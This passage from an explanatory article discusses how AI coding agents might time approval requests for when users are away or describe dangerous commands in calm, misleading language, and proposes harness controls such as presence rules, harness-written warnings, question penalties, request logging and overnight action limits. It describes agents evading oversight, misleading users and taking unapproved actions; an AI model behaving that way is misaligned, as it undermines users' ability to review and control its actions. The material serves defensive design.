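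A more practical reply is to take timing and wording out of the agent's control. The harness can set the timer and stop it when the user is away. Joshi proposes treating the user as present only if her own message started the current work, so a scheduled job cannot count her as present because she was there an hour earlier. He also wants the harness to display its own warning above the agent's description, since a model can describe a dangerous command in calm language. CodeBuddy's plain-language explanations make commands easier to understand, but the sample that IMDA reproduces is in the first person and appears to come from the agent. If so, it would not protect the user against a misleading description.

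Designers can also penalize the agent for unanswered requests. In *Right to History*, an agent loses a fifth of the budget it had reserved for an action if its request is rejected, and a timeout counts as a rejection. This removes the reward for asking at night, but penalizing questions can also make an agent ask too little. In one example from Wang and colleagues, an agent asks at once when the penalty for a question is 1.5 or less, but when the penalty is 8, it first searches three times without success. Searching first only takes longer when the agent is missing a fact, but an agent that avoids asking about a risky action might take it without permission, so the harness has to decide which actions need approval.

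Organisations can look for the problem in their records. AWS recommends logging when each request went out and when the reviewer responded, and IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers overrule agents. If an agent's requests cluster after midnight, the cause could simply be jobs that users scheduled for the night. The pattern would be more suspicious if the agent could have asked the same questions in the afternoon.

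Actions that are harmless individually can cause problems together. Forty small edits to a branch, each reversible and covered by the user's list, may amount to a redesign that she never wanted and has to sort out. Limiting how many actions an agent may take in one night without an answer would reduce this risk.
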